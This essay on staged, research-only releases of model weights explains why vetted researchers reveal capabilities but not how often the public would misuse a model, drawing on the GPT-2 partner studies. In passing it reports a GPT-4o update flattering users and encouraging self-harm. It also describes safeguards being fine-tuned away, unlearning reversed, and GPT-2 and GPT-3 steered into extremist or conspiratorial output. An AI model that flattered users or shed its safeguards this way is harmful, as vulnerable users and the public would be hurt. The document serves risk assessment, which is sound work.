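# What vetted researchers' use of model weights can reveal about public misuse

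## What a research-only release of model weights is

In a research-only release of model weights, an AI developer gives a trained model's files to approved researchers before deciding whether to let everyone download them. OpenAI shared its language model GPT-2 with research partners in 2019, and in 2022 Meta gave OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it. The developer usually wants to know what would happen if the public had the model, particularly how people might misuse it. How much a small group of chosen researchers can reveal about this depends partly on what the developer shares with them.

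### Weights, and what their holder can do

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes them as the parameters that determine what output a model produces from a given input. Training a good model is expensive, but the resulting weights are files that anyone with suitable software and enough computing power can run. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many such models are not open source in the older sense, because their developers keep the training data and much of the code private.

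Most people who use AI have hosted access, meaning that the model runs on the provider's computers and users send it text and get text back. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that this lets the provider monitor requests, limit their rate and block a user at any time. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the provider and do several things that a hosted user cannot.

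People who have a model's weights can use it in private. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone, but the developer also has no record of what a malicious user asks. Smaller models run on a personal computer, while large ones can be expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight high-end Nvidia chips even at reduced precision, which meant about $200,000 for the chips alone.

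A holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. People use it to teach a model a neglected language or a specialist task. They can also use it to remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Safeguards that are part of the weights, such as a trained habit of refusing, are often easy to train away. Others, such as filters that screen requests and answers, are separate from the weights, and a holder can run the model without them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse "unlearning", a family of techniques for making a model lose dangerous knowledge. Some providers also offer fine-tuning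 on hosted models, but they keep the weights and can watch what customers do.

Finally, a holder can copy the files and pass them on, altered or not, so a public release is permanent. The developer can remove the weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but not the copies people already have. The French company Mistral published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

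A developer that holds weights back can publish them next month, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, but a developer that has published them cannot close the model again. This difference between the two mistakes is the main argument for having an intermediate stage. However, delay also keeps the model from the many people who would have used it well, including the independent researchers who find flaws in it.

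### Between hosted access and public download

Developers have more than two options, and the options differ mainly in how much the developer can still see and undo.

| Form of access | Who gets in | What the developer can see | Whether the developer can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Account holders, or a chosen group | Requests, answers and accounts | Yes, at once |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Account holders, or a chosen group | The same, plus the data users train on | Yes, at once |
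| Research-only stage | Approved researchers | Applications, and whatever recipients report or publish | Only by asking recipients to delete their copies |
| Click-through download | Anyone who accepts the terms | Usually a username and email address | No |
| Public download | Everyone | Download counts and variants that people post openly | No |

The research-only stage is the period when only approved researchers receive the weights. It is easy to confuse with a click-through download because developers call both "gated", but a click-through gate keeps almost nobody out. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that Hugging Face users often need only agree to share their username and email address with the model's developer, though some developers ask for more.

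In another variant, researchers examine the weights on machines that the developer controls. They can inspect and alter the model, but they cannot copy the weights to their own machines. The developer can still see what they do and stop them, which makes them somewhat less independent. Releases that give researchers their own copy of the weights are the harder case.

### Vetting, terms and what the developer sees afterwards

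Vetting means checking an applicant's identity, affiliation, record and stated purpose before granting access. Developers set their own tests. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), which documents a family of models with several levels of access, lists what a reviewer may consider: the intended use, the risks of the applicant's sector, the countries where the applicant will deploy the model, its controls against abuse, and its evidence that humans oversee important decisions. These criteria are sensible, and they all favour organisations that have a legitimate purpose and can show procedures to support it.

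Successful applicants then accept a licence that typically limits them to research, forbids them to pass the weights on and rules out harmful uses. NTIA notes that licences with restrictions on use and redistribution can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly prohibited this. Those models were released publicly, to an unknown number of anonymous users. A developer has better reason to expect compliance from a few dozen named researchers whose universities have signed for them, because they have more to lose.

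Even if recipients comply with the terms of a research-only release, nearly everything the developer learns from it is what they choose to report. Before releasing the weights, the developer knows who applied and what they said they would do. Afterwards, it sees the papers recipients publish, the problems they report and the questions they send. It does not see the requests they type, the fine-tuning they try, the experiments that fail or the copies they make. Watermarks can help a little. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks built into weights that can identify a single copy of a model, so a developer could give each recipient a distinct version and trace a leaked copy to its recipient. However, determined people can defeat these watermarks, which show where a copy came from but not how anyone used it.

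### The decision the stage informs

At the end of the research-only stage, the developer decides whether to widen access. According to NTIA, releasing a model in stages allows time for safety research and for risks to become apparent before the next stage begins. Besides publishing the weights or refusing to, the developer can offer the model to the public as a hosted service, strengthen the safeguards and test again, or keep the weights with researchers for longer.

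In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, for two weeks of safety work while selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In November, Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, proposed releasing medium-risk models first to vetted researchers and auditors or through a similar restricted channel. 程 (2026) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, adopted a policy in December requiring it to consider a staged release for any model that matches or beats the strongest existing open-weight models but falls short of the frontier.

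### Three questions about misuse

Whether a model is safe to release depends on three questions that need different evidence: what harm the model can do, how easily its safeguards can be removed, and how often people would misuse it.

The harm a model can do depends on its capabilities, and for an open-weight release the relevant measure is their maximum. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess what a well-resourced group could get the model to do by fine-tuning the weights, as well as how the model behaves as shipped. Testers look for that maximum through capability probing, which measures how well a model can perform dangerous or dual-use tasks when pushed to do its best. For example, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the US company Thinking Machines, describes how the company fine-tuned copies of its model Inkling to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on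 weapons-related and hacking tasks.

A high score on such tests does not show how much the model would help anyone. That help is called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. If one group of novices attempted a laboratory procedure with the model and a similar group attempted it with only a search engine, the difference between their success rates would measure uplift.

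How dangerous a model is doesn't determine how easily its safeguards can be removed. Testers usually look for weak points by red-teaming, in which they are authorised to act as adversaries and try to find harmful behaviour or get round the safeguards. Before Inkling's release, for example, the outside firm Scale AI tested it for violations of Thinking Machines' rules for how the model should behave. Testers who have the weights can also measure tamper resistance, which is how well the safeguards built into the weights survive deliberate alteration. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, the useful measurement is how much time, money and skill the removal takes.

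Developers often judge results of both kinds by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Thinking Machines, for example, published Inkling's weights after concluding that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But NTIA warns that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist, and Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable by itself.

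The incidence of misuse is how often real people use a model to cause harm. It depends on the model, but also on how many people want to do that harm, whether they know of the model and whether they have an easier alternative. A model's capabilities can therefore be a poor guide to incidence. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Testing before release could have shown that those models were able to make such images, but not how many people would use them to do so. Conversely, testers could find a serious capability that hardly anyone ever tries to use.

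DeepSeek's policy also separates some of these matters, but in a slightly different way. According to 程, its evaluators ask what capabilities a model has, whether the model is inclined to use them, and whether the available safeguards reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. This inclination is the model's, not its users'. DeepSeek estimates the likelihood of harm at a later step by combining the test results with a model of the risk, and records how uncertain the estimate is.

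A research-only stage can tell a developer a good deal about what harm a model can do and how easily its safeguards can be removed. Both are properties of the files, so a malicious user who downloaded the same files would get the same model that the researchers tested. A skilled team with enough time and computing power can measure both before the public has access, even if it never finds every attack. The stage reveals far less about how often people would misuse the model, because vetting keeps those people out. NTIA acknowledged a version of this problem when it wrote that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arise only after its release. Thinking Machines looks for patterns of misuse in monitored public access, not in the work of vetted researchers.

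## Why vetted researchers are not a sample of the public

Vetted researchers are a poor sample of the people who would download a publicly released model, because the developer approved them partly for having no apparent wish to do harm. They also differ in skills and resources from threat actors, the people and groups who do try to cause harm. A developer that has given its weights to several hundred researchers and heard of no misuse could therefore be misled into expecting little misuse from the public. How far it is misled depends on which part of the expected harm it is trying to estimate.

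### The factors in expected harm

The harm that a public release adds in a year is roughly:

added harm = (users × share who attempt misuse × chance of success × harm per success) − harm expected without the model

Suppose a million people use a model and 1 in 10,000 of them attempts a fraud with it. If 5% of those 100 attempts succeed and each success costs a victim $200,000, the yearly harm is $1 million. If the same people would have succeeded 3% of the time with other tools, $600,000 of that harm would have happened anyway, and the release adds $400,000. If only 1 user in a million attempts the fraud, the added harm from the same model falls to $4,000. Because the factors multiply, a hundredfold error in the share of misusers produces a hundredfold error in the estimate of added harm, even if the developer has measured everything else well.

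Published risk models have much the same structure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the frequency of attempts by the probability of success and the size of the harm. A companion report on hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. It compares the result with a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. To estimate marginal risk, a developer needs a baseline that also includes the models people can already download.

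Of these factors, a research-only stage mainly helps estimate the chance of success, which depends on the model's capabilities and on how easily its safeguards can be removed. Researchers can also repeat their tests with older models to estimate the baseline. Their work can provide some evidence about the harm per success, which also depends on victims and defences, but very little about the number of users or the share who will attempt misuse. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), experts similarly use capability tests to estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed with the model, but rely on their own judgement to estimate the number of attempts per year.

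A successful attack usually takes several stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. An attack with five stages, each with an even chance, succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises the chance of completing one stage to 90%, the whole attack succeeds nearly 6% of the time. Researchers can often test one stage lawfully, such as finding a flaw in a copy of some software, when carrying out the whole attack would be a crime. They then have to estimate the whole attack's chance of success by multiplying, and the result is too low if real attackers who fail by one route can try another.

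Sources disagree about whether success is the factor that matters most. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats it as the factor that AI affects most immediately. In the hacking scenarios of Murray and colleagues, however, AI also increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and no single factor dominated. If that is right, a model could add harm by letting each criminal try more often, and tests of success would miss it. The estimates are tentative. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, language models playing experts supplied estimates at scale, and the report advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Even so, the factors that a research-only stage leaves open are among those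 on which experts agree least.

Intent is especially hard to estimate. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models the risk that a lone actor or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The evidence is poor both on how many people could make the virus and on how many would want to. Laboratory trials can improve the first estimate. Righetti expects slower progress on the second, and thinks government agencies with private information have the best chance of making any. Public records miss many attempts. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, while some experts told Righetti that the true number of people intending such an attack exceeds ten a year.

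### How researchers differ from threat actors

Researchers and threat actors want different things from a model. A researcher usually wants a finding to publish or report, and can stop after showing that the model will do something harmful, while a thief still has to complete the theft. When a researcher gets a model to write a convincing phishing email and reports it to the developer, the developer learns about how likely such an attempt is to succeed, but has not observed a case of misuse.

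Most people who plan to misuse a model have little reason to apply under their own names, and vetting turns away some of those who do apply. Both steps select people by intent, which is the trait whose frequency the developer wants to know. Approving more researchers through the same process does not remove this bias.

Differences in ability are less uniform. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes threat actors by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The table compares two of Zhang's worked examples with a plausible example of a university AI group that might receive weights.

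| Attribute | University AI group | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Can alter the weights | Little experience beyond consumer chatbots | Can build tools and workflows around a model |
| Domain knowledge (expertise in the harmful field) | Often slight outside AI | Graduate training in microbiology | Knows the concepts, but little about particular targets |
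| Organisation | A supervised team with defined roles | Works alone | Five people under an informal leader |
| Infrastructure (equipment and access already in hand) | University computers | A shared university laboratory | Commercial hacking tools and rented systems |
| Money | Grants tied to a stated purpose | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Months, shared with other projects | One to six months | One day to a week |

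The AI group is better than either threat actor at changing the model, but less able than the microbiologist to judge whether the model's biological advice would work. A biosecurity laboratory would have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Because each group is stronger than an attacker in some skills and weaker in others, a developer cannot correct for the difference by assuming that researchers are, for example, twice as capable as the public.

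Threat actors also vary widely in how much they spend and how long they prepare. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, spent the equivalent of about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about a quarter took 20 days or less to prepare and another quarter took more than 285. A research project with a fixed grant and a deadline of a few months resembles some of these efforts, but the developer can learn little from it about the others.

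### Experts can overestimate novices and underestimate criminals

Experts may get more out of a model than most of the public could, because they know which questions to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and half had only the internet. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. The predictions greatly overstated the difference that AI would make.

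The transcripts help explain why. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when they had to assemble DNA, the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. A trained biologist would have caught more of those errors. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit to novices. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

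Novices do much better when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A skilled researcher who gets everything they can out of a model therefore measures something closer to the most it can do than to what an ordinary user would get.

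Some studies avoid this problem by recruiting people who resemble the threat actors of concern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's tests of whether AI helps non-experts plan attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Participants in the biology arm needed at least one relevant college course but could not hold a degree in the subject. Most researchers who could pass vetting as biosecurity specialists would be too qualified to take part.

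Research can also underestimate what attackers could do if they have more time, money or freedom than researchers. A ransomware gang can spend ransom money on computing power and keep trying until something works. Zhang cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text on each attempt. Earlier tests that allowed less text had therefore underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do. Criminals can also use stolen passwords and attack real companies, which an ethics board would not allow researchers to do.

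Persistence matters even for people who start with little skill. Righetti estimates that of those who put a month into a biological plot, 32% would still be trying after three months, 8% after a year and 4% after two. The median answers to a survey that Righetti uses give a science or engineering graduate about a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort and about a 7% chance after a year. Together, these figures imply that the few who keep at it for at least a year account for 63% of the successes. A three-month research project would therefore miss most of the dangerous attempts, even if it gave a fair picture of the typical one.

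These errors do not cancel out, because they concern different people. The same tests could lead a developer to overestimate the harm from millions of novices and underestimate the harm from a few dozen gangs. An expert can also remove a model's safeguards and post the result, which a novice can then download without knowing how the expert did it, although the novice still has to do any laboratory work unaided.

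### What no misuse among 668 recipients would show

Suppose a developer gives its weights to 668 people, the number in one early research-only release, and sees no misuse. Assume, in the developer's favor, that the 668 are a random sample of future users, that they act independently and that the developer would learn of any misuse. If the true share of misusers is *p*, the chance that none of the 668 is a misuser is (1 − *p*)^668. That chance is at least 5% as long as *p* is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/668), or about 0.45%.

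The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* cases with no event, an approximate upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is 3/*n*. *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) credits the rule to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who proposed it in 1983. Here 3/668 also gives 0.45%, which would allow up to 4,500 misusers in a public of a million users.

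Medical researchers apply the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both answers would be weak for a research-only stage, because the developer cannot watch what recipients do and the stage may last only weeks or months. *Missing data as data* adds that a count of zero is reliable only if the reports behind it are truthful. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises against using the number of spontaneous, or voluntary, reports to calculate how common a side effect is. A developer that waits for researchers to get in touch has much the same kind of data.

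The rule gives the highest misuse rate consistent with the developer seeing no misuse. Another useful figure is the chance that the developer would see any misuse if a given share of the public were misusers. The last column of the table assumes that vetting keeps out 95% of misusers, which cuts their share among recipients to a twentieth of their share of the public.

| Share of the public who would misuse the model | Chance of at least one misuser among 668 random users | The same, if vetting excludes 95% of misusers |
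|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.003% |

A random sample of this size would almost certainly include some of the most common kind of misuser. A vetted sample would probably include none, even if one user in a hundred misused the model. If 1 in 10,000 users did, the developer would need about 30,000 random recipients, or about 600,000 vetted ones, to have a 95% chance of including at least one misuser. The vetted figure assumes that vetting excludes 95% of misusers. The true exclusion rate could be higher if people with bad intentions seldom apply, and the stage would then reveal even less. The developer would also have to find out what any misusers among the recipients had done.

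### What a discovery changes and what silence changes

Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 1 in 10,000 members of the public would misuse the model and that 1 in a million would. Bayes' rule gives how much a trial without misuse should change that belief. Imagine 200 releases, 100 at each rate, each preceded by a trial with 668 random users. On average, about 93.5 of the higher-rate trials and 99.9 of the lower-rate trials would show no misuse. The higher rate is therefore the true one in 93.5 of the 193.4 trials without misuse, or about 48%. Such a trial lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 48%, even though the two rates differ a hundredfold. If vetting excludes 95% of misusers from the trial, the probability falls only to 49.9%.

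A search for a flaw in the model's safeguards is much more informative. Suppose the developer again starts at 50%, this time that the safeguards have a particular weakness, and that a team of researchers would find the weakness 80% of the time if it exists and wrongly report it 5% of the time if it doesn't. Out of 100 models with the weakness and 100 without, the team would report 80 correctly and 5 by mistake, so a report raises the probability of the weakness to 94% (80 of 85). The team would report nothing for the other 115 models, 20 of which have the weakness, so the lack of a report lowers the probability to 17%.

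One demonstration is enough to prove that something is possible, whether or not the person who gave it resembles the public. If another team can repeat the result on the same files, little doubt remains. But frequency describes a population, and one person's success doesn't show how many others would try. Nor does it show how much the model would help a typical user. Gupta and colleagues accept that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists, but say that it cannot by itself establish whether access to the model helps non-experts in general.

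The machine-learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right that tests cannot prove safety, but a good search that finds nothing is still evidence, and in the example it cut the probability of a weakness from 50% to 17%. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the researchers were to find the weakness. If the team had only a 30% chance, because it had two weeks and a small budget, finding nothing would leave the probability at 42%. Since that chance depends on skill, money and time, a developer needs to know how hard the researchers looked before it can be reassured that they found nothing.

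Observed misuse would also be evidence of how common misuse is. In the random trial, a confirmed case would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 99%, but even if the higher rate were correct, a case would turn up only 6.5% of the time. Among vetted recipients a case would be rarer, and the developer would have to consider whether it meant that misuse was common or that the vetting was poor.

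### Vetted people who are themselves malicious

Approval does not guarantee good intentions, so a research-only stage might seem to sample misuse after all. Zhang's six attributes measure people's abilities but not their intentions. A conscientious microbiologist and a radicalised one can therefore have the same profile. The graduate researcher in Zhang's example already has relevant training and a university laboratory, so their application could look ordinary.

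For the gravest kinds of misuse, vetting might even favor the people more likely to attempt it. Righetti estimates that each year about 0.3 per million biologists with doctorates and laboratory training try to make a virus as a weapon, ten times the rate for science and engineering graduates. Experts are more likely to know the option exists and to expect to succeed. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, was an anthrax researcher. The estimates are very uncertain (the range for the biologists is 0.03 to 3 per million), but they are a good reason not to treat a doctorate as evidence that someone is harmless.

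The objection is therefore correct that misuse among recipients is possible, but that does not make the stage a useful measure of misuse. At Righetti's central rate, the chance that any of 668 such biologists would make an attempt in a given year is about 1 in 5,000, and at the top of the range it is about 1 in 500. A recipient who made an attempt would have strong reason to hide it, so the developer would probably count that person among the hundreds who had done nothing wrong. If the case were discovered, it would involve an expert with a laboratory, and the developer would learn little from it about a teenager making sexual images of classmates or a gang committing fraud.

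More common and less serious misuse would have a better chance of showing up, as the table's figure of 28% for a 1-in-100 rate suggests. For rare and catastrophic misuse, no realistic number of recipients would be enough to reveal it. Righetti counts roughly 150,000 biologists worldwide who have both a doctorate and the money to equip a laboratory. Under the central estimate, a developer that gave the weights to all of them would wait about 22 years for one attempt.

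## What the research partners of GPT-2 and OPT-175B found

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's OPT-175B (2022) are the best-documented cases of approved researchers working with a language model before its developer had decided on a full release. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so tests of their capabilities are now mainly of historical interest. The records are still useful because they show which questions about misuse the researchers took up and, for GPT-2, what else OpenAI relied on in its release decision.

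### How OpenAI shared GPT-2

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in four sizes, measured in parameters. The company published the smallest and held back the other three, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It then published the larger versions one at a time, ending with the largest in November. So for nine months, the public could use weaker versions while OpenAI and its partners studied the strongest.

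*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the work of four partner institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could misuse GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model's output, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods can detect machine-written text.

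Not all the partners needed the weights. OpenAI gave them the model under a legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text with the larger versions, or both. For Cornell's main survey, OpenAI generated the text itself. The GPT-2 partnerships were therefore partly a research-only release and partly hosted access for selected users.

OpenAI published a summary of the agreement for other developers to copy. A partner could use the model only for the purposes listed in its contract, and could not sell it or pass it on. Each partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks, write a final report, and submit papers for a safety review before publishing them. OpenAI therefore learned much more than a developer does when recipients merely accept a licence, but only about research projects it had already approved. Solaiman and colleagues found that each agreement took detailed negotiation, and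 suggested vetting participants once for access to several models. They also warned that every additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely.

### Cornell's surveys of readers

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch tested whether people believe news stories written by GPT-2. In their first studies a person picked the best results, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In one, each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 wrote 20 continuations of a real *New York Times* article, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. People found the chosen stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for real articles. In August 2019 OpenAI cited their finding that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles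 credible, compared with 83% for *New York Times* articles, and said such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

A follow-up in October used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three versions, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and gave it separate ratings, from 1 to 4, for how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers converted the total to a score out of 10.

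| Version of GPT-2 | Public release | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February 2019 | Not tested |
| 355 million parameters | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The mean score rose by 0.65 points from the 355-million to the 774-million version. It rose by 0.19 from there to the largest version, too little to distinguish from chance with that many respondents, though Kreps and McCain expected a larger survey to confirm a difference. When OpenAI published the largest version in November, it wrote that these results had made it "more inclined to release" the model.

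Cornell's work thus pushed OpenAI first towards caution and then towards release. The two results are compatible because the comparison with real journalism tested how convincing GPT-2 could be at all, while the comparison between versions tested the marginal risk of releasing the largest. Since the 774-million-parameter version was already public, the largest could add risk only through whatever it did better.

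The follow-up was a narrow basis for judging even that, because all the stories started from one sentence about one event and the study did not test fine-tuned versions, which a serious propagandist might use. An average may also be the wrong measure if a propagandist generates many stories and posts only the best. More readers gave a perfect score to the largest version (19) than to the next largest (14), but that difference could easily be chance. The readers' comments are more worrying than the scores. Some people noticed errors and still rated a story highly because it seemed plausible. Others suspected fake news, but none of them suggested that a machine had written it.

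Kreps and McCain did survey ordinary members of the public, but as possible targets of disinformation and not as possible users of GPT-2.

### Middlebury's imitation of extremists

At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie compiled four collections of extremist writing and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each, as a propagandist would. The white-supremacist collection contained the manifestos of five attackers, and the jihadist one contained translated speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. The anarchist collection contained material from a radical magazine and a book, and the Marxist-Leninist one contained works by Lenin, Mao and others.

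The team generated about 50 passages with each copy. Every passage began with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and the researchers fed the last sentence back into the model several times to get a longer text. Ideology is hard to measure, so they looked at the most distinctive words in each copy's output and checked whether software that sorts texts by topic would separate the four ideologies. The software largely separated them, but some passages strayed from their copy's ideology. One passage from the white-supremacist copy called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in the training data set out opposing arguments to refute them.

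McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that the fine-tuning took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine. The team had chosen the machine to match the resources of extremists without state support.

OpenAI summarised the result by saying that extremist groups can use GPT-2 for misuse. The experiment showed only that specialists in extremism who could fine-tune a model could produce extremist propaganda with ordinary equipment. The team did not test whether the propaganda would win recruits, and its experiment could not show whether extremists would bother to make it. The team also did not report which size of GPT-2 it fine-tuned. By October, anyone could have fine-tuned any of the three smaller versions.

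The Middlebury team also tested whether a detector could recognise the propaganda. It used GROVER, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that can write and detect fake news. GROVER missed far more of the text from the fine-tuned copies than from the original GPT-2, but it almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated. The researchers concluded that if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a group of accounts, investigators would have reasonable grounds for suspicion. This works only if the detector makes extremely few false accusations. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, a group of accounts with 1% of its posts flagged would look normal. The sample was also small, so the method is promising but not yet established.

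Within a year, misuse required even less technical skill. OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, but it gave the Middlebury researchers hosted access through a programme for academics. McGuffie and Newhouse no longer had to fine-tune the model. When they asked GPT-3 about the QAnon conspiracy theory, it answered neutrally and mostly accurately. After they put three conspiratorial questions and answers at the start of the prompt, it answered the same questions as if it believed the theory. A test that measures how much skill misuse requires can therefore go out of date with the next model. The GPT-3 study also shows that researchers can learn a good deal about a model's potential for misuse without its weights, at least when a prompt is enough to bring out the behaviour.

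### Oregon, Texas and the missing examples

Researchers at the University of Oregon were developing "bias probes", inputs designed to reveal whether a model tends to produce stereotypes or other skewed output. Such output can hurt people even when users mean well. In similar tests of its own, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest versions of GPT-2.

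Researchers at Texas took up the problem Middlebury had run into with GROVER. They studied how well detectors recognise text from versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on specialised material, and whether a detector built for one language model works on another. Both projects were still under way when OpenAI released the full model, so at most their early findings could have informed the decision to release it.

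A later paper from Texas illustrates how hard it is for such researchers to find examples of real misuse. In *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022) wanted to detect fake scientific abstracts. They knew of no published paper containing text from a neural language model, and no collection of GPT-2's technical writing from real use existed, so they fine-tuned the public 355-million-parameter version to produce fakes and trained a detector to catch them. A detector trained on physics needed only a few hundred labelled examples to work well on biomedicine. That result is useful to a journal editor, but the fakes were the researchers' guess at what a forger would produce.

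### What OpenAI learned from watching forums

OpenAI also said in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It based this mainly on monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, not on the partners' experiments. People on those forums could already download the smaller versions of GPT-2, so OpenAI was observing, however imperfectly, how the public used them.

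Solaiman and colleagues divided malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest contains people with few skills who act out of ideology or curiosity. As an example of the harm such people can do, they cite the internet users who goaded Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, into posting abuse in 2016. The middle tier contains moderately skilled programmers who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for spamming websites. The highest contains skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state, which security specialists call advanced persistent threats.

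The monitoring covered the two lower tiers best, since their members often discuss their plans openly. OpenAI found people talking about misusing GPT-2, including a few who announced explicit plans. Most of them seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed the talk to the publicity around the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. By November OpenAI had also seen discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. It concluded that the threat from the lower tiers was less immediate than it had thought.

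Solaiman and colleagues considered groups in the highest tier the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but acknowledged that these groups were notoriously hard to observe. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

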